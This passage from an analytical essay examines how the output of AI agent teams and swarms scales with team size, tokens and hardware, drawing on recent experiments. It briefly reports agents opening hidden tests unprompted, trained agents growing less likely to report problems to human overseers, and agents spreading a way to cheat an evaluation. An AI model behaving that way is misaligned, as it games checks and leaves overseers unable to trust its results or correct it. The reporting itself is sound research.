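In a separate test, Wu and colleagues reorganised the agents on the model of Brooks's surgical team, putting specialists under a central coordinator and restricting messages between them. On five applications, this system completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. It also used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. With so few applications, the four-point difference may be due to chance.

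Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports research in which two coding models working together did worse than one working alone.

### Work that goes step by step

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team did nothing in parallel that saved time, and according to Kim and colleagues, the messages used up tokens that the agents needed to keep track of the game.

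Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested every team size from one to eight agents. They used a smaller and a larger version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, mainly on exam questions from six subjects. In each of three rounds, every agent read the conversation so far and added a reply. The first agent then wrote the team's answer. Token use grew with the square of team size, so larger teams used more total compute.

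The small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse as agents joined. The larger ones, with 70 or 72 billion, often improved with a few agents and then declined. On logical subjects such as abstract algebra, Llama's accuracy fell by as much as 27 points between one agent and eight, since one wrong step can invalidate the steps that follow. Errors did less harm in philosophy, where Llama did worse in medium-sized groups but partly recovered with eight agents, when many repetitions of the usual answer outweighed the earlier confusion.

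Adding agents makes a team's conversation longer, and models often handle long texts badly. To separate the effect of team size from that of length, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. Qwen still scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. The large losses in logical subjects are better evidence than the exact position of the peak.

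Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, identified the cause of one failure in step-by-step work. They analysed 1,902 runs in which between one and sixteen agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small Python programs. Larger teams could use more tokens. In the "distributed" task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to combine the parts. In the "chained" tasks, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation.

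One of the chained tasks, an invoice calculation with eight steps, succeeded in nine out of ten runs with two agents and in nine out of ten with four. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, it failed all ten times. The agent that calculated tax had instructions to leave the result unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoice had instructions to round everything once at the end. In smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and saw how the instructions fitted together. In the teams of eight, the agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled how to do it.

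Splitting a chain this finely sometimes works. Sixteen agents with one step each completed a sixteen-step billing calculation in all 20 runs under the usual conditions. The success counts need some caution, because agents in the main experiment opened the hidden tests unprompted in 234 runs. But the main findings hold when Destefanis and Aste exclude runs in which agents read files outside their workspace.

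Adding an agent to step-by-step work therefore adds a handoff where information can get lost, and may save no time. In these cases *s* can be zero or negative over the range tested. A negative *s* means that a bigger team achieves less in total.

### How messages grow with the team

On the main chained task, Destefanis and Aste found that the number of messages grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.92, in teams of two to eight. This is close to the power of 2 implied by Brooks's count of communication channels. The distributed task gave an exponent of 1.76 in one batch of runs and 2.44 in another with the same model and prompts, so a single batch gives an unreliable estimate. Part of the growth on both tasks came from agents with nothing to do, because each task had only four parts or steps to hand out. In teams of eight on the distributed task, the four agents without a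 part sent 62% of the messages.

On the distributed task, messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight, while the number each agent sent to each other agent fell from about 3 to 1.3. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. Most pairs that ever communicated had usually made contact early in the run, and only a few kept writing to each other afterwards.

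The sixteen-step chain is a cleaner test because every agent had something to do, even in teams of sixteen. Messages per run rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then stayed at 46.8 with sixteen. Between eight and sixteen agents, teams switched to broadcasts: messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

However, each broadcast in a team of sixteen goes to fifteen other agents. If every agent reads every broadcast, a team of eight reads about 121 messages per run and a team of sixteen about 522. Reading therefore still grows with roughly the square of team size, even though writing has levelled off. At these sizes the messages are short and reading them may take little compute, but the plateau doesn't show that teams can grow without adding coordination work.

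Kim and colleagues found similar growth in the total number of turns, where a turn is one piece of reasoning and one response. It rose as roughly the 1.7th power of team size, from 7.2 for a single agent to 44.3 for a hybrid team. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. However, their fit mixes the effect of team size with that of team structure. Teams of three took 11.4 turns when the agents worked independently and 26.1 when they debated.

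Shared files can replace some of this traffic, because an agent writes a file once and all the others can read it. When Destefanis and Aste required eight agents to coordinate through files, output tokens fell by 42% on the distributed task. On the chained task they rose by 10%, because those agents were already passing their work in files. Telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator made no reliable difference, and the others didn't send it a larger share of their messages. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, by contrast, the system routed all communication through the orchestrator.

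*Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of trained agent organisations, also found that public communication grew faster than the number of agents, while code output grew more slowly.

### What a maximum score hides

Teams of two, four and eight agents each succeeded in all ten runs of a simple version of the distributed task, so no larger team could have had a higher success rate. By that measure *s* is zero, but we can't infer from this what the same eight agents could do with a bigger program.

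Any test with a top score of 100% has this problem to some degree. A system that starts at a score of *x* can improve by a factor of at most 1/*x*, so a team of four can show linear returns only if one agent scores 25% or less. Every average single-agent score that Kim and colleagues report is above 25%, so even a team of four that scored 100% would have appeared to have diminishing returns on all their benchmarks.

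Increasing returns can show up briefly when a single agent scores close to zero. Suppose the first doubling of the team raises the score from 1% to 3%, which is an exponent of 1.58. At that rate, the score would reach 27% after three doublings and 243% after five. Since a score can't exceed 100%, the measured exponent must fall, even if the team's ability to solve harder problems keeps growing as before.

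The same limit affects the S-shaped curves that some researchers have found. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen Qian's group, who connected hundreds to thousands of agents in networks and found that performance followed a logistic curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Any score with a maximum has to level off eventually, so we can't tell from the shape alone whether the extra agents had nothing useful left to do or scores were approaching the test's maximum.

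Measuring speed on a fixed job can hide returns in a similar way. Suppose a job has one hour of sequential work and nine hours that divide perfectly. Four agents finish it in 3.25 hours, 3.08 times as fast as one agent. If the divisible work grows to 36 hours and the sequential part still takes one hour, the four agents finish in ten hours, the time one agent needed for the original job. They do 3.7 times as much work in the same time, which raises the exponent from 0.81 to 0.94. Whether real projects grow this way depends on what the extra work is worth and whether the sequential part stays the same size.

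## Trained agent organisations and runs with thousands of agents

Most of the models in the team experiments had no practice at working with others, whereas most people start a job with years of it. The models' weak results may therefore reflect a lack of training rather than a limit on AI teams. *Avalon-M1*, which the company General Reasoning released in November 2026, tests this possibility with agents that learned to work together.

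### A company staffed by one model

General Reasoning started from an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. Copies of this model hold every position in a small company. One copy, the CEO, reads the task, makes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, with titles such as "Quantitative Analyst" or "Data Engineer". It can also fire them or change their tools. All the copies have the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read since they started.

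The agents share files and communicate on a message board similar to Slack. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all, and can open the complete record of any other agent's work. An agent receives new messages only after it finishes its current step.

General Reasoning trained the agents by reinforcement learning in 147 environments, in some of which attempts lasted more than five hours. After each attempt, every agent received credit or blame for the whole organisation's result, with no estimate of its own contribution. Moonshot had avoided this with Kimi K2.5 by training only the agent that gives the orders, because it is hard to tell which of the workers under it deserves the credit. General Reasoning also put a time limit on each attempt, so the agents gained from dividing the work if that got more done before the deadline.

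With the simple method, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. After training, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16, with an average gain of 3.6 points. It scored 39.0% against the single copy's 23.8% on a set of advanced olympiad-style proofs, and 42.5% against 38.1% on a finance benchmark. The gains were largest on knowledge work that agents could divide between them, and there were none on the coding benchmarks.

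The best evidence that training matters is how models without it performed in the same organisation. General Reasoning tested Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's own finished version of the same base model, and it did worse there than on its own on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. So did another model, Inkling Small. It is still unclear how general the learned skill is, because the trained agents had practised with this message board and these hiring tools, and some of their advantage may be familiarity with them.

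Training made the organisations put more effort into coordination. On the tasks studied, the share of opening plans that gave each specialist one component to build fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that had some agents build and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%. The share of attempts that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, team leads went from about 1% of hires to 11%, and most information came to pass through them, although nobody had told the agents to form a hierarchy.

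A shared reward can remove conflicts of interest among agents without ensuring that they stay open with the humans overseeing them. The agents in General Reasoning's safety tests, like those in Patel's imagined firm, had no conflict between workers and managers. They almost always refused to take harmful actions, but as training went on, they became less likely in two of three scenarios to report a problem to their human overseers. General Reasoning suspects this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though it did not test that explanation separately.

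### The same tokens in a third of the time

Nine agents write more than one agent, so part of the gain might come from extra thinking. When General Reasoning let a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as an organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisations' gain. Eight agents that worked separately, with one of their answers then selected, also reached similar average scores. On average, then, talking to one another added little to the quality of the agents' results.

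The organisations did save time, taking about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as the eight separate agents. These are calculated running times, which *Avalon-M1* calls "derived latency". On EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks, organisations started more slowly because they first had to plan and hire. Those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test.

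### From one specialist to eight

Coordination took up 12% of working time in organisations with one specialist and 30% in those with eight, an average increase of six percentage points each time the number of specialists doubled. If every agent had to spend 12% of its time on each colleague, eight colleagues would take up 96% of it. The slower increase is what one would expect of a hierarchy, where the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of staff.

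Code output grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists produced about 2.3 times as much code as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where there was always more to build, and 0.31 on fixed tasks. All three exponents are far below those for cities.

Coordination time explains only a small part of this. If one specialist spends 88% of its time on the work itself and eight specialists each spend 70%, the eight's total working time is still 6.4 times as long. Some of the remaining loss must come from duplicated work, waiting, or tasks that didn't need more code. Some of it may not be a loss, because a specialist that tests and reviews other agents' work can improve a program without adding a line.

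*Avalon-M1* acknowledges that lines of code are only a proxy for output. It also leaves the CEO out of its count of agents, which matters a good deal in such small groups. With the CEO included, going from one specialist to eight means going from two agents to nine, a 4.5-fold increase. If the CEO does as much of the work as anyone else, the overall exponent rises from 0.41 to about 0.57, and the exponent for open-ended tasks from 0.66 to about 0.91. The data also cover only three doublings in the number of specialists, so they are weak evidence about a company with a thousand.

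### OpenAI's curves for 1, 4 and 16 agents

In September 2026, Toby Ord used curves published by OpenAI to compare how many tokens a single agent, a swarm of 4 and a swarm of 16 needed to reach the same benchmark score, rather than comparing their scores at equal token use. According to Sunehag, Ord estimated that on SEC-Bench Pro, a software-security benchmark, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and sixteen needed about twice as many as four.

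| Agents | Total tokens for the same score | Tokens per agent | Shortest possible time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 |

The parallel exponent *s* is about 0.5. The four agents work at the same time and each writes half as many tokens as the single agent did, so they can finish in half the time. Four times the agents therefore give twice the speed, and 4^0.5 is 2. The step from 4 agents to 16 gives the same value.

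Other comparisons gave somewhat higher exponents. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord concluded that running ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts the exponent *s* between about 0.5 and 0.7. Imas and colleagues used this analysis. With a training-inference trade-off *c* of 1, the formula *a* = *s*(1 + *c*) puts the total AI exponent *a* between 1 and 1.4, so returns to a whole installation could be anywhere from constant to clearly increasing.

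Ord equates his exponent with λ, the economists' "stepping on toes" parameter for human researchers, and Clark thinks that swarms scale much like human teams. If so, AI has no apparent advantage in returns to scale. But Ord had hoped for a lower number, because he thinks a low λ would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

These exponents measure output by how many tokens one agent would need to match it, and other measures give other exponents. On AISI's hacking tasks, the longest task an agent could complete grew roughly as its tokens to the power 0.65. If that held for swarms too, four times as many agents would match one agent with twice the tokens, and the longest task they could complete would be only 57% longer. *s* would then be about 0.33 when output is measured by task length.

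The curves also stop early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, can take in about a million tokens at once, and beyond that an agent has to work from summaries. Ord wrote in a forum comment that a single agent's curve would probably flatten at that point, which might make swarms competitive. He added that ten agents writing 900,000 tokens each would also depend on summaries, because they could not read one another's work in full. He thought the argument might have some merit but found it "tricky to nail down".

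*Avalon-M1* gives some reason to think that training can reduce the number of tokens a swarm needs. With an exponent of 0.5, nine agents would be three times as fast as one and would use three times as many tokens. General Reasoning's organisations were also about three times as fast, but they reached slightly higher scores with the same number of tokens as a single agent. Nine agents that never paused would have written three times as much in that time, so if the speed figure describes full organisations of nine, only about a third of the agents were writing at any moment, on average. An idle agent uses little compute, because its chips can serve someone else. The exponent is still about 0.5 when measured against the number of agents, but close to 1 when measured against tokens.

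I would not put much weight on that second number... 

The comparison counts only the tokens that agents write, but nine agents also have to read the task, the files and one another's messages. Comparing scores at equal token counts is also a weaker test than Ord's, because if the single agent's score had already levelled off, it might have done nearly as well with half the tokens.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

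The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a flow under a smooth external force can break down in this way, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof.

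OpenAI launched the effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few easier questions. Agents could communicate within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a newer version of the model and used its Codex system to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

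The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits the programmer Simon Willison's estimate that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

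If 10,000 agents produced all of this, on average each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. They can't all have read every message, because each would have had to read more than eight a second for three and a half days.

So a very large group of agents can work on a single hard problem and succeed, which nobody could have inferred from experiments with eight or sixteen agents. We don't know how many of the 10,000 were needed. Perhaps a few dozen did the decisive work while the rest tried approaches that failed. If so, returns diminished long before the group reached 10,000, though the extra agents could still be worth paying for when no one knows in advance which approaches will fail.

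Estimating an exponent requires results from at least two sizes, and OpenAI reports no attempt by 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem under the same conditions. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000, but these figures can't be used to estimate an exponent because the problems differ and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution to build on. The number of agents, the model and the instructions also changed during the run. Even a clean comparison would need several runs at each size, because chance might move the date of a single proof by days or weeks.

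Sunehag suggests comparing such collectives with a system that works under continuous human direction but also keeps shared notes, assigns parallel workers, and has the same compute, tools and storage. The comparison should include the resources spent on supervision in the human-directed system and on self-organisation in the collective. He also cites a swarm of mathematical research agents in which some agents spread a way to cheat the evaluation while others tried to stop them.

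### A database built twice

Cursor, which makes coding tools, has tested how much a swarm's organisation matters. Its first large swarm built a web browser that worked but fell far short of polished software. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a second attempt, this time at a different task that the old swarm had struggled with. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite in another programming language from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet.

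Cursor ran its old and new swarms with the same models and the same four-hour limit, and graded the results on millions of database queries. Across four combinations of models, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests at the cutoff, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one.

The old swarm running xAI's Grok 4.5 recorded 68,000 changes to the code in under two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, before Cursor paused it. It had more than 70,000 conflicts, in which agents had made incompatible changes to the same files. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of these. Planning agents that didn't know about each other had built three packages for handling queries. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and scored 80%.

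In the new swarm, planners divide up the goal and separate workers write the code. Planners record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts between workers. When a file gets too big, the system blocks further changes until another agent has split it up. The agents also write a short guide that every new agent receives when it starts.

This experiment also shows that lines of code can be a poor measure of output. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one wrote only 9,908. Measured by lines of code, as in *Avalon-M1*, the old swarm would have been more than six times as productive, even though it was the worse organisation.

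The same models therefore achieved more in the same time when they were better organised, but Cursor didn't vary the number of agents, so we can't tell what more agents would have added. It ran two models on their own as a check on costs but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. He suspects that swarms scale well mainly because each agent can focus on a narrow piece of work, and less because the agents work in parallel. If he is right, running agents one at a time, each starting fresh on its own piece, might give much of the same benefit more slowly.

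Detailed specifications helped too. Thoughtworks' *Coding agent swarms* (2026) points out that Cursor's browser project and a similar Anthropic project that produced a compiler could both rely on detailed existing specifications. SQLite's manual served as the specification here. A specification answers many questions that a team would otherwise have to discuss, so these projects may be easier to divide than most work of their size.

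Spending did not track quality either, as the cheapest combination of models cost $1,339 and the most expensive $10,565, with similar results. When GPT-5.5 did everything, its workers alone cost $9,373. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, the workers cost $411. Choosing cheaper workers would have saved far more money than changing the size of the team.

### Paying for speed

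Suppose *N* agents finish a job *N*^*s* times as fast as one agent. If all of them keep working throughout, they use *N*^(1 − *s*) times as much compute in total. With an *s* of 0.5, a hundred agents finish ten times as fast as one but use ten times as many tokens. Such a swarm makes sense only if finishing sooner is worth the extra compute.

How many agents to use then depends on the cost of delay. If one agent's tokens for the job cost *p*, and waiting as long as one agent would take costs *v*, the total cost is

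*p* × *N*^(1 − *s*) + *v* × *N*^(−*s*).

The cheapest team has *N* = *s* × *v* / ((1 − *s*) × *p*) members, which is *v*/*p* when *s* is 0.5. For example, with *s* at 0.5, a job might take one agent 100 hours and $200 of tokens, at a company that loses $100 for every hour of delay. Using one agent would cost the company $10,200, of which $10,000 is lost to delay. The cheapest team would be 50 agents, which would finish in about 14 hours, with $1,414 spent on tokens and $1,414 lost to delay. If delay cost nothing, the company should use one agent.

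When there are many jobs, it is better for agents to work separately. Sixteen agents working separately on sixteen one-day jobs finish them all in a day. If they work together on one job at a time, each job takes six hours, so the first result arrives 18 hours sooner but the whole list takes four days.

Adding agents speeds up some jobs only to a point. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can start only when the steps before it are complete. For example, a task might have 64 one-hour steps in 16 stages of four, with each stage depending on the whole of the previous one. One agent needs 64 hours and four agents need 16. Sixteen agents also need 16 hours, because only four steps are ever ready at once. The exponent relating speed to the number of agents is therefore 1 up to four agents and zero after that. Chai also rates each run by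 the share of steps completed and by the best result from any step. A search for a proof or a better training recipe depends on the best result, which may not improve much when agents try many more options.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains in ability, and Ord's figures support him on compute. Clark expects returns to improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where a group achieved more than the sum of its parts. But a large saving in time can itself make a problem practical to solve. One agent writing at the average pace of the Navier–Stokes group would need a century to produce 130 billion tokens, though it might need far fewer tokens to match the group. If Ord's exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 held up to 10,000 agents, it could do so with between 1% and 6%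 of the tokens, taking one to six years compared with the group's 88 hours. Even the lower figure is 1.3 billion tokens, or 1,300 times what GPT-5.6 Sol can take in at once, and Ord's curves end before one million tokens.

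## How better hardware turns into more AI output

A company can finish a job sooner by adding agents and paying for the extra tokens, or by running the same agents on faster chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak computing performance per dollar as the older H100 at the end of 2025. A developer can use the extra performance to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, train a better model or do more research experiments. These uses don't all raise output by the same amount, so 2.3 times the hardware isn't necessarily worth 2.3 times the staff.

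### Why faster copies need no extra coordination

Going from fifty agents to a hundred roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might need to communicate. If the owner instead doubles the speed of the original fifty, the number of pairs stays the same. The agents exchange the same messages but write and read each one in half the time, so coordination doesn't take up a larger share of their time.

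Speed also shortens steps that have to happen in order. In the earlier example of a 100-hour project with 20 hours of sequential steps, ten agents need 28 hours, but one agent at ten times the speed needs 10 hours.

If new chips make each copy *u* times as fast and let the owner run *w* times as many copies, output on a joint task rises by a factor of

*u* × *w*^*s*.

Ten times the hardware can run ten times as many copies of an AI, or the same number of copies ten times as fast. If the parallel exponent *s* is 0.5, the lower of Ord's estimates, running more copies multiplies output by 3.2, while running them faster multiplies it by ten. An even split, with about 3.2 times the copies and 3.2 times the speed, multiplies output by 5.6. On independent jobs, where *s* is 1, all three choices multiply output by ten.

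Faster chips shorten only the time an agent spends running its model. Agents also wait for tests to run, web pages to load and people to reply. If these waits take up 30% of an agent's working time, making the model ten times as fast gets the job done only 2.7 times as fast.

### What calculation, memory and links contribute

A language model reads all the tokens of a document together, so its reading speed depends on how many calculations the chips can do per second. It writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Writing speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second.

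Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Fetching the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token, whether the rack is writing for one user or for hundreds, so serving many at once makes better use of it. If each user is an agent, and *B* agents each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the two kinds of work take about

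calculation: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds.

The rack can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. Up to 869 agents, memory is the limit, and each added agent raises total output while slightly slowing the others. Above 869, calculation is the limit, so adding agents slows the others without raising total output.

The same formulas show what happens when only one part of the hardware improves. The table assumes the owner runs enough agents to keep both calculation and memory fully used.

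| Change to the rack | Agents | Speed of each agent | Total tokens | Output on a joint task if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 869 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the calculation speed | 3,476 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Twice the memory bandwidth | 348 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Both | 869 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Faster calculation doubles the total number of tokens by running four times as many agents at half the speed. This suits a company that has to answer thousands of customers. On a joint task with an *s* of 0.5, it doesn't increase output at all, and even choosing the best team size would add only 6%. Extra bandwidth produces the same total number of tokens with fewer, faster agents, which raises output on the joint task by 58%.

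Real racks gain less from extra bandwidth than this. Epoch AI calibrated its formulas against 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the hardware achieved only 30% of its stated bandwidth, and that each step of writing carried a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. For a lone agent, each step then takes about 2.9 milliseconds to fetch the parameters plus the fixed delay, so doubling the bandwidth would make the agent only 22% faster.

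The fixed delay has several causes, including communication between chips and the time needed to start each piece of work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports in its *InferenceX Articles* that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of Nvidia's chips, while memory latency, the wait before data starts to arrive, has not improved. Better software can remove some of the other delays. Some manufacturers also build memory directly into the processor. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* puts the data rate of one such chip, made by Groq, at about 15 times that of Nvidia's B200.

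Links between chips matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. In tests described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, a rack of 72 closely linked chips could spread parts of the DeepSeek R1 model over 32 of them while generating text, but a system that linked eight chips could use only those eight. Memory size can matter as much as speed. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, which allowed another DeepSeek model to be divided up more efficiently. Output per dollar rose 2.31 times at moderate speeds, although each chip cost 20% more to own and run.

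A chip's peak calculation speed can therefore be a poor guide to how many agents it supports. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its H200 chips. That is a manufacturer's best case, and it is measured per unit of power rather than per dollar, but it is far above the gain in peak performance per dollar. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines calculation, memory and links in one index. Epoch AI used this index to find that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw compute.

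### Better models and more experiments

Better chips also raise output through training, but only once the developer has finished a new model. The total AI exponent *a* then applies, which is *s*(1 + *c*) by the earlier derivation.

Training needs good links between chips even more than running a model does, because tens of thousands of chips must keep exchanging results during one calculation. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that better chips account for only about 27% of the growth in training compute, while 40% comes from using more chips and about 33% from training for longer.

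Much of a developer's hardware goes to experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the total.

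The formula for *a* counts only training and inference, not experiments. A developer with twice the hardware per dollar can test twice as many ideas, or test the same ideas on models that use twice the compute. Experiments on separate ideas need little coordination, but the second hundred ideas may be worse than the first. Any better training method that these experiments produce would raise output beyond what *a* predicts, some months or years after the chips arrive.

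### Current growth rates

The table gives recent estimates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, and from the institute's related work.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | latest year |
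| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |

Only the first row measures better hardware for the same money. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must be growing about 1.7 times a year. Higher spending has therefore contributed more to the growth than better performance per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a more even split in the largest machines built between 2019 and 2025, where the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year.

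Total computing capacity is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI had estimated that it grew about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes 2023, when sales of new computing power rose roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, but was 91% higher for chips bought in 2025 than for those bought in 2024. These figures use manufacturers' specified peak speeds and leave out servers, buildings and electricity. They also depend on who is buying. Google's v6e chip appears almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than what an outside customer would pay.

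### How many workers is a better chip worth?

Suppose hardware per dollar improves *k* times and the AI's owner spends the same amount as before. AI output rises *k*^*a* times. A human organisation that multiplies its staff by *m* raises its output *m*^*b* times. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *k*^(*a*/*b*).

One-for-one replacement would give *m* = *k*, which is correct only if *a* equals *b*. The table shows a tenfold improvement in hardware, using illustrative exponents.

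| Total AI exponent *a* | AI output | Staff needed to match it if *b* = 0.8 | Staff needed if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 20 times | 42 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 18 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 10 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.66 | 4.6 times | 6.7 times | 4.6 times |

Counting replaced workers understates the value of better hardware whenever *a* is greater than *b*. If *b* is 0.8, this is true even when *a* is 1 and AI has no increasing returns, because a human organisation gets less from each additional person. If *a* is 0.66 and *b* is still 0.8, the count overstates the hardware's value, because ten times the chips are worth less than seven times the staff.

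For the switch from the H100 to the GB300, *k* is 2.3. If *b* is 0.8, the new chips have the same effect as about four times the staff when *a* is 1.3, and about twice the staff when *a* is 0.66. The choice of exponents matters less for one generation of chips than for a tenfold improvement, which takes almost six years at the current rate.

The exponent *a* applies only once a developer has trained a new model. On a joint task with an *s* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.8, ten times as many copies of the old model match the output of only 4.2 times as many staff. Copies that run ten times as fast match the output of 18 times as many staff, because a firm can't hire people who think ten times as fast and has to hire more people instead.

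The evidence so far doesn't settle whether *a* is above *b*. The earlier estimates of *a* range from 0.8 to 1.4, while *b* is about 0.7 in large open-source teams and about 1 where people can split the work between separate firms.

### Which installations become competitive first

AI Impacts suggested in 2017 that a huge AI installation might match people dollar for dollar before a small one does. The two exponents show how big it would have to be. Call the hardware that does one worker's work a unit, and suppose that a unit costs ten times as much as the worker. An installation of *N* units produces *N*^*a*, measured in the output of one worker. For the same money an employer could hire 10*N* people, who produce (10*N*)^*b*. The two are equal when

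*N* = 10^(*b*/(*a* − *b*)).

With an *a* of 1.3 and a *b* of 0.9, *N* is about 178. An installation of 178 units costs as much as 1,778 workers, and both groups produce as much as 841 people working alone. Larger installations produce more than human groups of equal cost, although a single unit still costs ten times as much as a worker. If only better hardware made units cheaper, and it improved by 49% a year, a single unit would take nearly six more years to match a worker's cost.

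The result is very sensitive to the exponents. If *a* is 1.1 instead of 1.3, the crossover moves from 178 units to about 32,000. If *a* stays at 1.3 but people can split into separate firms, so that *b* is 1, the crossover moves to about 2,150 units.

If *a* is below *b*, small installations become competitive first. For example, if *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.9 and a unit costs half as much as a worker, AI is the better buy only in groups of up to 512 units. METR's comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun looked more like this case, since agents were the better buy only on small budgets.

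The crossover at 178 units also assumes that their owner trains a better model as the installation grows. A bank that rents 178 units' worth of someone else's model can't do that. Its returns depend on *s*, which has been below 1 on joint tasks, so it gains no advantage from renting at scale. Any size advantage would go to the developers, who can spread one training run over all their customers. Small customers would benefit from the better model as much as large ones.

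### Late software and waiting hardware

A hardware overhang, in which there are enough chips to run many AI systems before the software exists, is more likely the later the software arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the view that cheap computing power would soon lead to human-level AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, but they were more interested in how the timing of that AI would affect what happened next. Sandberg explained their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*.

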